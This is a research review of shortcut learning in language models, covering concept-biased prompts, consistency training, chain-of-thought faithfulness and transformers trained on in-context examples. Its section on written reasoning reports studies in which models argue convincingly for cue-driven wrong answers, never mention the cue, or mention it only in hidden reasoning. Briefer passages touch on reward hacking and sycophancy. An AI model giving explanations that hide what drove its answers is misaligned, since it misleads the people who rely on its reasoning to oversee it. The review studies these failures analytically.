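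The proposed remedy was to add an instruction during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. At test time, the prompt instead encouraged the model not to rely on the correlation. The best of six such training instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, plausibly because the model learned to favour ambiance only when told to.

Africa and Mani (2026) built on this design in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including four from the Llama 3.1 family, plus Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-OSS. For training, they kept only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This filter is stricter than Yuhang Zhou and colleagues', because ambiance alone now predicts the label of every training review. They tested the models on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

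Africa and Mani then gave the models *consistency training*, which rewards agreement between a model's answers and needs no human labels. In one version, the model answers each prompt three times and then trains on the answer it gave the highest probability. This could help if the shortcut appeared in only some of the answers. But a model that labels every review mentioning ambiance as positive is already consistent, so rewarding agreement wouldn't correct the shortcut.

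Consistency training had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut. It weakened the shortcut in half of 173 runs, no more than expected by chance, and the average change was under 4 points for the methods that train on the model's own answers. The same kind of training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and usually increased sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's mistakes. Two other methods trained the models to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. One weakened the ambiance shortcut by 13.2 points on average and the other strengthened it by 9.5, but neither effect was consistent enough in direction to rule out chance. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first round of fine-tuning had failed to produce the flaw, so these figures measure changes in a shortcut the model already has, not how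 easily models of this size acquire one.

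## Concepts as shortcuts in prompts

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned each model on thousands of skewed reviews, but a prompt has room for only a few, so they used eight demonstrations. They drew these from the same datasets, gave them to the chat version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo, and measured Bias@C again for the same concepts. Unlike GPT-2 and OPT, this model had been trained by OpenAI to follow instructions.

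### The biased prompt and the balanced prompt

For each concept, the researchers made two kinds of prompt. In a *biased prompt*, the concept always comes with one label. In a *balanced prompt*, it comes with each label equally often. With food as the concept, the layouts are as follows (grouping the demonstrations by type for readability):

| Part of the prompt | Biased prompt | Balanced prompt |
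|---|---|---|
| Opening | Instruction to predict the sentiment | Same |
| Two demonstrations | Review: [food] Sentiment label: positive | Same |
| Two demonstrations | Review: [food] Sentiment label: positive | Review: [food] Sentiment label: negative |
| Two demonstrations | Review: [no food] Sentiment label: negative | Review: [no food] Sentiment label: positive |
| Two demonstrations | Review: [no food] Sentiment label: negative | Same |
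| End | Review: [test review] Sentiment label: | Same |

Each prompt has four positive and four negative labels, so neither favours a label by showing it more often. For the shoe reviews and CEBaB, the labels are ratings from 0 to 4, and the instruction explains the scale. Ratings of 3 and 4 count as positive.

The pattern in the biased prompt is stricter than the one in the filtered training data, because the reviews that don't mention food are all negative. A model could learn that mentioning food means "positive" and that not mentioning it means "negative". Either rule would raise Bias@C. However, the prompt instructs the model to judge sentiment, which should make the intended rule easier to find than in a prompt with only "Input:" and "Label:".

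The researchers repeated each test with three different selections of demonstrations and published the averages.

### Results for each concept

The fifth column shows how far Bias@C moved towards the label that accompanied the concept in the biased prompt. It is the difference between the published values, and a negative number means the bias moved the other way. The last column shows the accuracy on texts that mention the concept, first for the balanced prompt and then for the biased one. The last two rows come from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

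| Concept | Label with the concept | Bias@C, balanced | Bias@C, biased | Shift towards the label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 0.95 | −2.64 | 3.59 | 45.63 / 47.20 |
| Shoes: colour | positive | 9.46 | 10.99 | 1.53 | 49.54 / 46.59 |
| Shoes: style | positive | 11.58 | 12.56 | 0.98 | 53.91 / 54.35 |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.58 | 3.99 | 0.41 | 96.40 / 96.17 |
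| IMDB: comedy | positive | 3.70 | 5.64 | 1.94 | 95.82 / 94.71 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 6.40 | 5.45 | −0.95 | 94.33 / 94.26 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 2.97 | 1.70 | −1.27 | 98.21 / 98.84 |
| Yelp: service | positive (disputed) | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 98.60 / 98.58 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.87 | 1.17 | 2.04 | 97.79 / 98.46 |
| CEBaB: food | positive | 0.66 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 64.35 / 59.90 |
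| CEBaB: service | negative (disputed) | 0.65 | −2.77 | 3.42 | 62.08 / 65.53 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | positive | 2.58 | 2.21 | −0.37 | 64.96 / 62.45 |
| BoolQ: country | no | −1.80 | −2.90 | 1.10 | 83.99 / 83.11 |
| BoolQ: history | yes | −3.88 | −3.93 | −0.05 | 83.90 / 82.82 |

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues conclude that biased prompts increase concept bias. Across the twelve sentiment concepts, the mean absolute value of Bias@C rose from 3.65 to 4.44, and the bias for nine of them moved in the direction of the prompt. The average shift was 1.2 points, which is a better summary than the rise in absolute values because absolute values understate a change that crosses zero. For example, the bias for shoe size moved 3.59 points, but its absolute value rose by only 1.69. On BoolQ, the bias for one concept moved about a point in the expected direction, and the bias for the other hardly moved.

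The word "disputed" marks a contradiction in the paper. According to the text, the biased prompts paired service with negative labels on Yelp, and Bias@C for this concept went from positive to negative. In the results table, the Yelp value stays positive and the CEBaB value turns negative, and the headings also reverse the labels given in the text. In the June 2024 version, which Zhou and colleagues list as accepted by the ACL conference, the headings for the two service concepts still conflict with those in the fine-tuning tables.

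Swapping the two entire columns can't explain this, because the accuracies, about 98% for Yelp and just over 60% for CEBaB, fit the datasets they are listed under. The bias values may have been swapped along with the headings, in which case the count of nine is still right. But if only the headings are wrong, the bias for both service concepts shifted in the opposite direction to the prompt's. The count then falls to seven of twelve and the average shift to 0.5 points. If the concepts are treated as independent measurements, the standard error is about 0.5 points for the first average and 0.6 for the second. The evidence for an overall effect therefore depends largely on which labels the service prompts used.

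### How much a few points can tell us

A one-point shift in Bias@C is very small. With two labels, half of the shift is the average change in how much more often the model answers "positive" when the concept is present. The average shift for the six IMDB and Yelp concepts is 0.45 points, half of which is roughly one answer in 450.

Yelp has 4,000 test reviews, which Bias@C divides into four groups. If each group had 1,000 reviews, about five changed answers would be enough to produce the shift for service. The groups are probably uneven, and in a smaller group fewer changed answers would be enough. The paper reports neither a significance test nor the spread of results across the three selections of demonstrations.

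Accuracy was also near its ceiling on IMDB and Yelp, so a shortcut could raise accuracy on the favoured label only slightly, though it could still lower accuracy on the other label a lot. Most of these reviews were evidently easy for GPT-3.5, so a weak bias would seldom change its answer. Comparing label probabilities could reveal such a bias, but these tests calculated Bias@C from the final answers alone.

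Accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 76.80% to 76.42% on average. Nearly all of this drop comes from food in CEBaB, where accuracy fell by 4.45 points. Accuracy on CEBaB reviews that don't mention food fell even more, from 61.06% to 54.55%. The extra rule that no food means "negative" could have contributed, but with the biased prompts for service, accuracy rose by more than 3 points both on reviews that mention service and on those that don't. A shortcut wouldn't be expected to help with both. The choice of demonstrations may move CEBaB accuracy by several points, even after averaging three selections. Bias@C subtracts accuracies from each other, so such changes partly cancel, but they make a shift of 2 or 3 points less convincing.

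### The bias that balanced prompts leave

The largest biases in the table appear even with balanced prompts. Shoe style had a Bias@C of 11.58 when the demonstrations paired style equally with both kinds of label, and the biased prompt added less than a point. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias under balanced prompts to a spurious correlation already in the model, and leave removing it to future work. GPT-3.5 may associate style with praise, but Bias@C is an observational measure, so the value could also come from differences between the reviews.

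With five ratings, averaging over all ten pairs of ratings gives

$$\text{Bias@C} = 0.4(\Delta_4 - \Delta_0) + 0.2(\Delta_3 - \Delta_1)$$

where Δ₄ is the difference in accuracy between top-rated reviews with and without the concept, and so on down to Δ₀ for the lowest rating. The middle rating drops out, and the two extreme ratings count the most.

Suppose happy buyers mention style in simple praise, such as "Gorgeous, I wear them every day", while angry buyers mention it as a concession, as in "Gorgeous, but the heel snapped." A classifier will often give the angry review a 1 instead of a 0, which counts as a full error. If accuracy on reviews that mention style is 10 points higher for rating 4, 5 higher for rating 3, 5 lower for rating 1 and 15 lower for rating 0, Bias@C is 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. A classifier that responds only to the praise and complaints in each review could produce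 this value.

"Style" is also a poor choice for a concept meant to be irrelevant to sentiment. The words most strongly associated with it in the shoe reviews include "stylish" and "comfort", which are usually praise, and "frumpy", which is a complaint, so a sentiment classifier has to use them.

Results from the fine-tuned models give some support to this explanation. DistilBERT and Llama 2 still had biases of 9.79 and 11.62 on style after the researchers discarded reviews to balance the labels. So three models, trained in different ways, had similar biases on style even with balanced data or a balanced prompt, and the simplest thing they have in common is the test reviews. This isn't conclusive, because the models may also have all learned to associate style with praise from their original training text.

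Colour is different because GPT-3.5 had a bias of 9.46 with the balanced prompt, while both fine-tuned models were below 4 after training on the original data. If the reviews that mention colour were responsible, the bias should have been large in all three models. It seems more likely that the cause was a preference GPT-3.5 already had or something about the chosen demonstrations.

Differences between reviews matter less for the shift from one prompt to the other, because the test reviews are the same both times.

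### Pairs of reviews that differ only in the concept

A better test would use two versions of each review, one with the concept and one without. Let *x*ᵢ be the review without it, *x*ᵢ′ the same review with it, and *s*(*P*, *x*) the probability that the model answers "positive" to *x* after the prompt *P*. The average effect of mentioning the concept is

$$E(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s(P, x_i') - s(P, x_i)\right]$$

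where *N* is the number of pairs. For the shoe reviews, *s* could be the predicted rating instead.

With the balanced prompt, *E* measures the model's preference when the demonstrations contain no pattern. If the value of 11.58 for style comes only from differences between reviews, *E* should be close to zero. The increase in *E* from the balanced prompt to the biased one measures the shortcut. Repeating the comparison with many selections of demonstrations would show how much of the increase depends on which demonstrations were chosen.

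The edits must not change the sentiment, which is difficult. An experimenter could add "They are lace-ups" to a complaint about a broken sole, but "They have a classic look" would add praise. The sentence that ChatGPT added to the zoo review has a similar problem, because saying that a café has limited choices is a small complaint. *CURE* (2025), a paper on removing concept shortcuts from models, notes that the quality of generated texts depends on the wording of the request and on the generating model's biases. A model that associates style with praise may well add a flattering sentence when asked for a neutral one.

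People should therefore check the edits. A third version of each review, with a neutral sentence on another subject such as the day the shoes arrived, would also help. Any added sentence makes a review longer and may dilute its sentiment, so the third version would show how much of the change is unrelated to the concept.

Some recent experiments already use half of this design. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) pairs a biased and an unbiased prompt on the same question and counts how often the biased one changes the answer. This pairing avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones. In one version, the demonstration questions end with the word "squares", which goes with a particular answer letter. But this cue is a fixed word, so the result can't show whether a model would pick up a subject that people mention in many different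 ways.

### Why the effect was small

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty forming a strong shortcut from a few examples that each describe the concept differently. This combines two explanations, the number of examples and the variety of their descriptions, and the first is weaker.

A model can follow a cue even when the prompt contains few examples. With four demonstrations, Tang and colleagues' planted sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy on SST2 by 34 points. If the model labelled negative reviews as accurately as positive ones before the change, that drop alone corresponds to a Bias@C of about 34 points, compared with an average shift of 1.2 for concepts.

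More examples don't guarantee a strong concept shortcut either. Fine-tuning on skewed reviews changed Llama 2's bias by only 1.8 points on average, not much more than eight demonstrations changed GPT-3.5's. The researchers call the effect of prompts marginal compared with fine-tuning, which is true compared with fine-tuning DistilBERT but much less so compared with fine-tuning Llama 2. GPT-3.5, like Llama 2, may have gained little from a shortcut because it could already classify the reviews.

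Varied wording is a more plausible reason for the contrast with planted triggers, because it leaves the model no phrase to copy. *Inoculation Prompting* also treated concepts as hard to notice. Its second experiment, with food instead of ambiance, left out the concept tags to make the pattern less obvious. The number of examples could matter more for such cues, as it did for text length. Eight examples may have been too few for food or music to have much effect, but Yuhang Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the number.

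The type of model and the instruction could also explain why the concepts had so little effect on GPT-3.5. In the ambiguous prompts of Si and colleagues, the wording of the topic also varied from review to review, yet the base model davinci was nearly undecided between topic and sentiment, unlike text-davinci-002. Varied wording alone therefore doesn't make a model immune. GPT-3.5 had both instruction training and a prompt that named the task. Running the biased prompts again without the instruction, on both a base model and a chat model, would separate these influences. A second test would plant a fixed sentence in the GPT-3.5 prompts. If the sentence had a large effect, varied wording would be the likely reason that the concepts had so little. If it also had little effect, the model or the instruction would be a better explanation.

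### Later work on concepts

Follow-up research has mostly returned to fine-tuning. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on concept-biased versions of the Yelp, IMDB and shoe datasets, with an instruction to classify each review. It then compared two ways of scoring the model's answers during further training. The concept pattern was in the training data, whereas the GPT-3.5 experiment used sets of biased demonstrations in the prompt.

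The survey by Song and colleagues lists only two studies of concept shortcuts, both under text classification. One is by Yuhang Zhou and colleagues. The survey's example of cities and countries matches the benchmark by Yuqing Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models. The survey marks concept shortcuts as possible but not yet studied in depth for information extraction, inference, question answering and other reasoning tasks. The two BoolQ concepts provide limited evidence on question answering and show little sign of an effect.

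The closest recent work on prompts concerns social bias. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Silent Amplifier* that the selection of examples contributes to spurious correlations in language models, and propose a method that reduces the resulting biases without a significant loss of accuracy. The same concern applies to concepts. If every rejected application in a prompt's examples mentions a foreign degree, the model might treat the degree as a reason for rejection. Testing this would require a balanced prompt and pairs of applications that differ only in where the degree comes from, the same controls as for the shoe reviews.

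No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of concept-biased and balanced prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the original experiments, all the calls to GPT-3.5, including those to label concepts and write new reviews, cost about $300.

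## Written reasoning and shortcuts

In most of the experiments so far, the model gave its label straight after the test text. It can also write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. For the steak review, a model might write that tough meat and salty sauce are complaints and then answer "negative". A cue can affect this reasoning as well as the label, because the model writes both after the same demonstrations. Writing out the reasoning may therefore not protect against the food rule, even though a sensible argument about the review wouldn't need that rule.

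### When the answer is always (A)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as identifying which of two sentences is sarcastic or working out whether a set of directions leads back to the start. They ordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct one was always (A). A model could therefore match the demonstrations equally well by solving the questions or by always picking (A).

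Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) on new questions. In some settings, reasoning even led a model to a biased answer that it would not have given without reasoning first. *Lie to Me* (2026) says in its summary of the finding that the explanations never mentioned the features that influenced the answers.

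The pattern doesn't mislead every model. Chua and colleagues found its effect on GPT-3.5 too weak to study. The effect is also hard to isolate, because a model may prefer the first option whatever the demonstrations contain. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found that in questions about images, cues such as option order and hints had large effects even without demonstrations. Adding biased demonstrations significantly increased these effects only in models trained to reason.

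### A wrong answer with a good argument

Chua and colleagues misled GPT-3.5 much more with a visible mark. They put a black square next to the correct option in every demonstration and next to a wrong option in the test question. They also used the bets from Hindsight Neglect, and a prompt in which one demonstration was the test question with a wrong answer. The demonstrations had no explanations, but the model had to reason step by step before answering. The table shows how often it gave the wrong answer the cue suggested.

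| Cue | Without the cue | With the cue | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 12.5% | 64.2% | 0 of 55 checked |
| Outcome of the bet | 13.2% | 47.6% | 0 of 15 checked |
| Wrong answer in a demonstration | 12.5% | 48.0% | 0 of 46 checked |

The comparison for the bets is the fairest because its clean prompt also had demonstrations, half of which broke the outcome rule. The clean prompt for the square had no demonstrations. A square beside an option might also suggest an answer by itself, and the experiment has no condition where the square appears only in the test question.

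One test question was about what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth over time. The correct option was investment tax credits, but the answer in a demonstration was a falling stock of capital goods. GPT-3.5 chose the falling stock and wrote that it can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology, which raises productivity. It wrote that tax credits can stimulate growth but ranked them lower. The response contains no reference to the demonstration, so someone who saw only the response couldn't tell where the answer came from.

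Another response to the same question said that a falling stock was a sign of declining investment and unlikely to produce growth, but then chose that answer anyway. Chua and colleagues read 363 of GPT-3.5's responses to exam questions with various cues. In 27% of them, the model argued coherently for the biased answer. In another 24%, it gave the biased answer, but its reasoning contradicted that answer or had other obvious flaws.

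These two kinds of error correspond to two ways in which a cue can reach the answer. If *r* is the text of the reasoning, the probability of a label *y* is

$$p(y \mid P, x) = \sum_r p(r \mid P, x)\, p(y \mid P, x, r)$$

The prompt *P* appears in both factors, so a cue in the prompt can change which argument the model writes, as in the coherent response about capital goods, or change the answer it gives after a sound argument. Reasoning therefore protects against a shortcut only if the cue has little effect on the argument and the argument largely determines the answer.

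Some evidence suggests that models' written reasoning often doesn't determine their answers in sentiment classification. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. On SST-2, general-purpose models' answers seldom changed. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, 40% of the steps mattered on SST-2, compared with over 90% on school mathematics. However, a review may contain several complaints, any one of which is enough for a "negative" label, so removing a useful step may leave the answer unchanged.

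### Shortcut Suite

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) take a more favourable view of reasoning. They built a set of tests called Shortcut Suite, mainly for natural language inference, and ran it on eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model answered with and without reasoning, and with and without three demonstrations. The table shows the published accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the eight models.

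| Test pairs | No demonstrations | Reasoning only | Three demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 58 | 63 | 60 | 64 |
| Overlap: the second sentence reuses words from the first | 68 | 74 | 55 | 58 |
| Subsequence: it repeats a continuous stretch of the first | 48 | 51 | 33 | 43 |
| Constituent: it repeats a complete clause | 40 | 47 | 28 | 39 |
| Negation: it ends with a phrase like "and green is not red" | 45 | 51 | 44 | 52 |
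| Position: "and red is red" or similar, repeated five times | 49 | 54 | 50 | 53 |
| Style: the first sentence is in Biblical English | 51 | 55 | 52 | 56 |

The rows for overlap, subsequence and constituent cover only the pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and random guessing would score 50% on them. The other rows have three possible labels.

Chain of thought raised average accuracy in every row of Yuan and colleagues' results, but it also raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by 5 points. Without demonstrations, the gap between ordinary pairs and those with added negation shrank only from 12.4 points to 11.5. The gap for position hardly changed, and the gap for style grew slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but with these three cues the models got better at inference in general without becoming noticeably less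 sensitive to the cue.

For the other three shortcuts, we can compare accuracy on misleading pairs with accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Reasoning narrowed the gap between the two by 8 to 9 points on average, but the whole improvement comes from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without this model, the average gap widened slightly on all three tests. On the constituent test, Llama 2 had scored 96% where the shortcut was right and 1% where it was wrong, so it was answering "entailment" (that the first sentence implies the second) almost every time. With reasoning it scored 54% and 42%, which is close to guessing. Reasoning helped GPT-4 more clearly on this test, raising its accuracy on misleading pairs from 80% to 94% with almost no loss on the others. On misleading subsequence pairs, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 61%.

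When the models answered directly, the three demonstrations reduced accuracy on misleading overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs by 12 to 15 points. With demonstrations, accuracy on misleading overlap pairs fell with model size, from 75% for the smallest Llama 2 to 49% for the middle one and 4% for the largest. Without them, size made little difference (40%, 42% and 41%). Yuan and colleagues report that larger models use shortcuts more in both settings, but on this test their figures show this only with demonstrations. When the models had demonstrations and also wrote out their reasoning, accuracy rose with size, from 35% to 51% to 66%.

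The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence after reasoning. The stated confidence rarely fell below 60% and often far exceeded the models' accuracy, especially on the shortcut tests. High stated confidence therefore doesn't indicate that a model has avoided a shortcut.

### Cues in the test text and cues in the demonstrations

Shortcut Suite puts its cues in the test texts. Its three demonstrations are random pairs from an ordinary dataset, with no planted pattern, so the tests mostly measure shortcuts the models already learned in training. In the terms of Song and colleagues' survey, these shortcuts are instinctive, while a preference for (A) learned from the prompt is acquired. The two sets of results don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of shortcut.

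Reasoning can help with an instinctive shortcut by adding steps the model would otherwise skip. Working out who recommended whom may reveal that shared words don't settle the question, and nothing in the prompt favours the overlap rule. But when every demonstration has (A) as its answer, the prompt supports the wrong rule. If that pattern has already made (A) the likely answer, the model can write an argument that leads there. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it needs a direct test. The same model would answer the same questions with the cue either in the demonstrations or only in the test text, each time with and without reasoning.

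Models can also reason through a task and still get it wrong. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro reasoned that this implies the professor recommended the bankers, because the two sentences were "syntactically identical". The shortcut is visible in that reasoning. Models can also rationalise an answer when the prompt contains no planted misleading cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and some argued for "yes" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

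Yuan and colleagues ran one experiment with demonstrations from the shortcut tests themselves, using GPT-3.5 without reasoning. Its accuracy on misleading overlap pairs was 90%, compared with 39% with ordinary demonstrations and 84% with none. Results with these demonstrations were better than with none in seven of the nine shortcut columns, although the paper describes them as still worse. Some of the demonstrations were presumably counterexamples to the shortcut. Demonstrations also helped in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, where models had to predict grades from data that included misleading features. Without examples, longer reasoning made several models' predictions worse, but adding examples made all the models more accurate at every length of reasoning.

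Reasoning may weaken the effect of some patterns just by separating the demonstrations from the answer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models are worse at inferring a rule from demonstrations when they reason first, and attributed part of this to the extra distance. That distance could help when the pattern is accidental, and it might be why the always-(A) pattern had so little effect on GPT-3.5. The black square still had a large effect, perhaps because it also appeared in the test question.

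### Models trained to reason

Newer reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three of these models with similar models that lacked this training but also reasoned before answering. Some prompts had a cue in the question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and others had one in the demonstrations. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of answers that switched to the one the cue suggested. The second is the percentage of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

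| Model | Professor's opinion | Black square | Wrong answer in a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19 / 59 | 13 / 25 | 10 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 / 7 | 20 / 1 | 15 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8 / 68 | 22 / 35 | 22 / 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 / 13 | 15 / 1 | 20 / 2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15 / 47 | 16 / 17 | 15 / 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 / 5 | 14 / 1 | 7 / 0 |

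A neutral phrase added to the prompt switched only 1% to 4% of answers, so the cues had a real effect. Training models to reason didn't consistently reduce this effect. The reasoning models acknowledged the cues far more often than the non-reasoning models did, but they acknowledged cues in the demonstrations less often than the professor's opinion. Even the demonstration cue with the highest rate was acknowledged in only 49% of the answers it switched.

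An acknowledgement isn't always accurate either. Gemini's reasoning model had switched its answer in only 24% of the cases where it wrote that the professor had influenced it. Following the square is reasonable if it has marked the right answer every time, and Gemini's model sometimes wrote that the user seemed to want the marked option. A shortcut is much easier to catch when the model explains it like this than when it invents an argument about capital goods.

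Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat models mention cues less because their training also rewards how convincing a response looks. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, and the response that didn't mention the cue usually scored higher. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have access to the scoring models used in training.

Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test with the correct option always first, on newer models including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Models with and without reasoning training were similarly susceptible, and both rarely mentioned the pattern. The reasoning models more often acknowledged an asterisk beside the correct options. The researchers suspect that models mention cues that seem like reasonable grounds for an answer. An asterisk, unlike the position of earlier answers, can pass for information about the question. If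 they are right, models may also fail to mention a food rule, because it isn't a reasonable way to judge a review.

Much of the other recent work uses hints in the question, including Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, the model acknowledged the hint only in its hidden reasoning, and in another 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the cases. These rates may not hold for demonstrations, since the models in Chua and Evans's tests acknowledged a professor's opinion more readily than a pattern.

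Training can also make the reasoning itself less sensitive to cues. Chua and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on clean questions, then fine-tuned it to give the same reasoning when the user suggested an answer. None of this training involved black squares, but the model's rate of following them fell from 64% to 34%. Control training, which fine-tuned the model on its own responses to clean prompts, lowered the rate to 47%, so part of the improvement didn't come from learning to ignore suggestions. On the bets, the rate of following the outcome fell from 48% to 38%, compared with 47% after the control training.

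## Where the behaviour comes from: training experiments and internal mechanisms

Outside researchers can't rerun GPT-3.5's training with small changes to see where its shortcuts come from, so some train a small model from scratch on only labelled examples. This lets them control all the data from which the model learns to use examples. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) did this, mostly with pictures, in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Other researchers have looked inside trained language models for the parts that carry information from the demonstrations to the answer.

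### A model trained only on labelled examples

The main dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of water birds and land birds. In the training pictures, most water birds have water behind them and most land birds have land, so a model can often guess the type of bird from the background. A separate image network, kept unchanged, turned each picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The model they trained was a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, with 80 million parameters. Its input was a sequence

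$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{n+1})$$

where *x*ᵢ is a picture and *y*ᵢ its label. This is the layout of a prompt, with *n* demonstrations followed by a test case. The model had to predict each label from the picture and everything before it, and training minimised the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} -\log p(y_i \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i)$$

which is low when the correct labels get high probabilities. There were 2 million sequences, with *n* = 512. Within each kind of bird, 10% had the unusual background, so a rule based only on the background would have got 90% of the training labels right.

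In the test, the demonstrations had the same skew, but the final picture was equally likely to show any of the four combinations of bird and background. The main measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations. A model that followed only the background would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four demonstrations and 84.8% with 512. The model was ignoring its context because every training sequence had posed the same task, so it had stored the difference between the birds in its weights. This is an extreme case of recognising a task instead of learning it. The model was also considerably more accurate on birds with the usual background. Training did not discourage this, because the background predicted every label the model had to predict equally well.

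### Changing what the training rewards

The first change shuffled the order of the 768 numbers, with a new order for each sequence but the same order for all pictures within it. No fixed rule in the weights works for every order, so the model had to learn from the demonstrations which numbers go with which label. It did, and worst-group accuracy now rose from 70.9% with four demonstrations to 92.6% with 512.

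The second change was meant to stop the model from using the background. The researchers inserted a separate query picture after each demonstration and computed the loss only on the predictions for these queries. All four combinations were equally common among the queries, so the background rule was right only half the time. The researchers also blocked the rest of the sequence from using the queries, so the model still had to learn from skewed demonstrations. An easier method, which balanced only the last picture and left the rest of the training unchanged, worked well at the full length, but the model still relied on the background in shorter contexts.

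On Waterbirds, using the queries as well as shuffling worked no better than shuffling alone, apparently because the embeddings held little information about the background. A simple classifier trained on 512 embeddings could identify the bird about 95% of the time but the background only about 65%. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracting it from those with the other.

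They compared the transformer with two standard training methods. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training, which looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. *GroupDRO* looks for the weights with the lowest loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\text{ERM:}\ \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) \qquad \text{GroupDRO:}\ \min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

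Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in group *g*. ERM can reach a low average loss while failing on a rare combination. GroupDRO prevents this, but it needs a background label for every training example. For each test sequence, the researchers used each method to train a new classifier on the demonstrations alone.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 512 demonstrations. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond, and the cue is the person's sex, since few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the only text dataset, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is a word such as "never" or "nothing".

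| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary sequences | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| With shuffling | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| With balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 | 86.9 |
| With both | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds-severe and CelebA, the transformer needed both changes to beat ERM and GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, the three methods performed about equally well. The transformer also had an advantage in this comparison because it had already trained on millions of sequences from the same dataset, while the other two methods used only the demonstrations.

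This advantage is clearest in short contexts. With 16 demonstrations from Waterbirds-severe, the transformer scored 76%, ERM 2% and GroupDRO 3%. ERM rose to 35% with 32 demonstrations, which suggests that the shorter contexts contained no birds with the unusual background. If so, classifying by bird and classifying by background fit the demonstrations equally well, and the transformer must have learned its preference for the bird in training.

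### Transfer to tasks with other cues

The transformer trained on Waterbirds with both changes could learn some new tasks. With no planted cue, it told other pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy after 100 demonstrations. When the researchers swapped the two labels, its worst-group accuracy fell by only about 5 points. But on Waterbirds-severe, it got every bird with the usual background right and every bird with the unusual one wrong. It had learned to ignore the backgrounds in its training pictures, but this did not protect it against a stronger background cue.

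Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained models on many tasks. Each sequence used two of 191 categories from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. To create a cue, the researchers replaced some of the embedding numbers in 10% of each category's examples with numbers from the other category. The categories and the replaced numbers changed from sequence to sequence, so ignoring any one feature was no longer enough.

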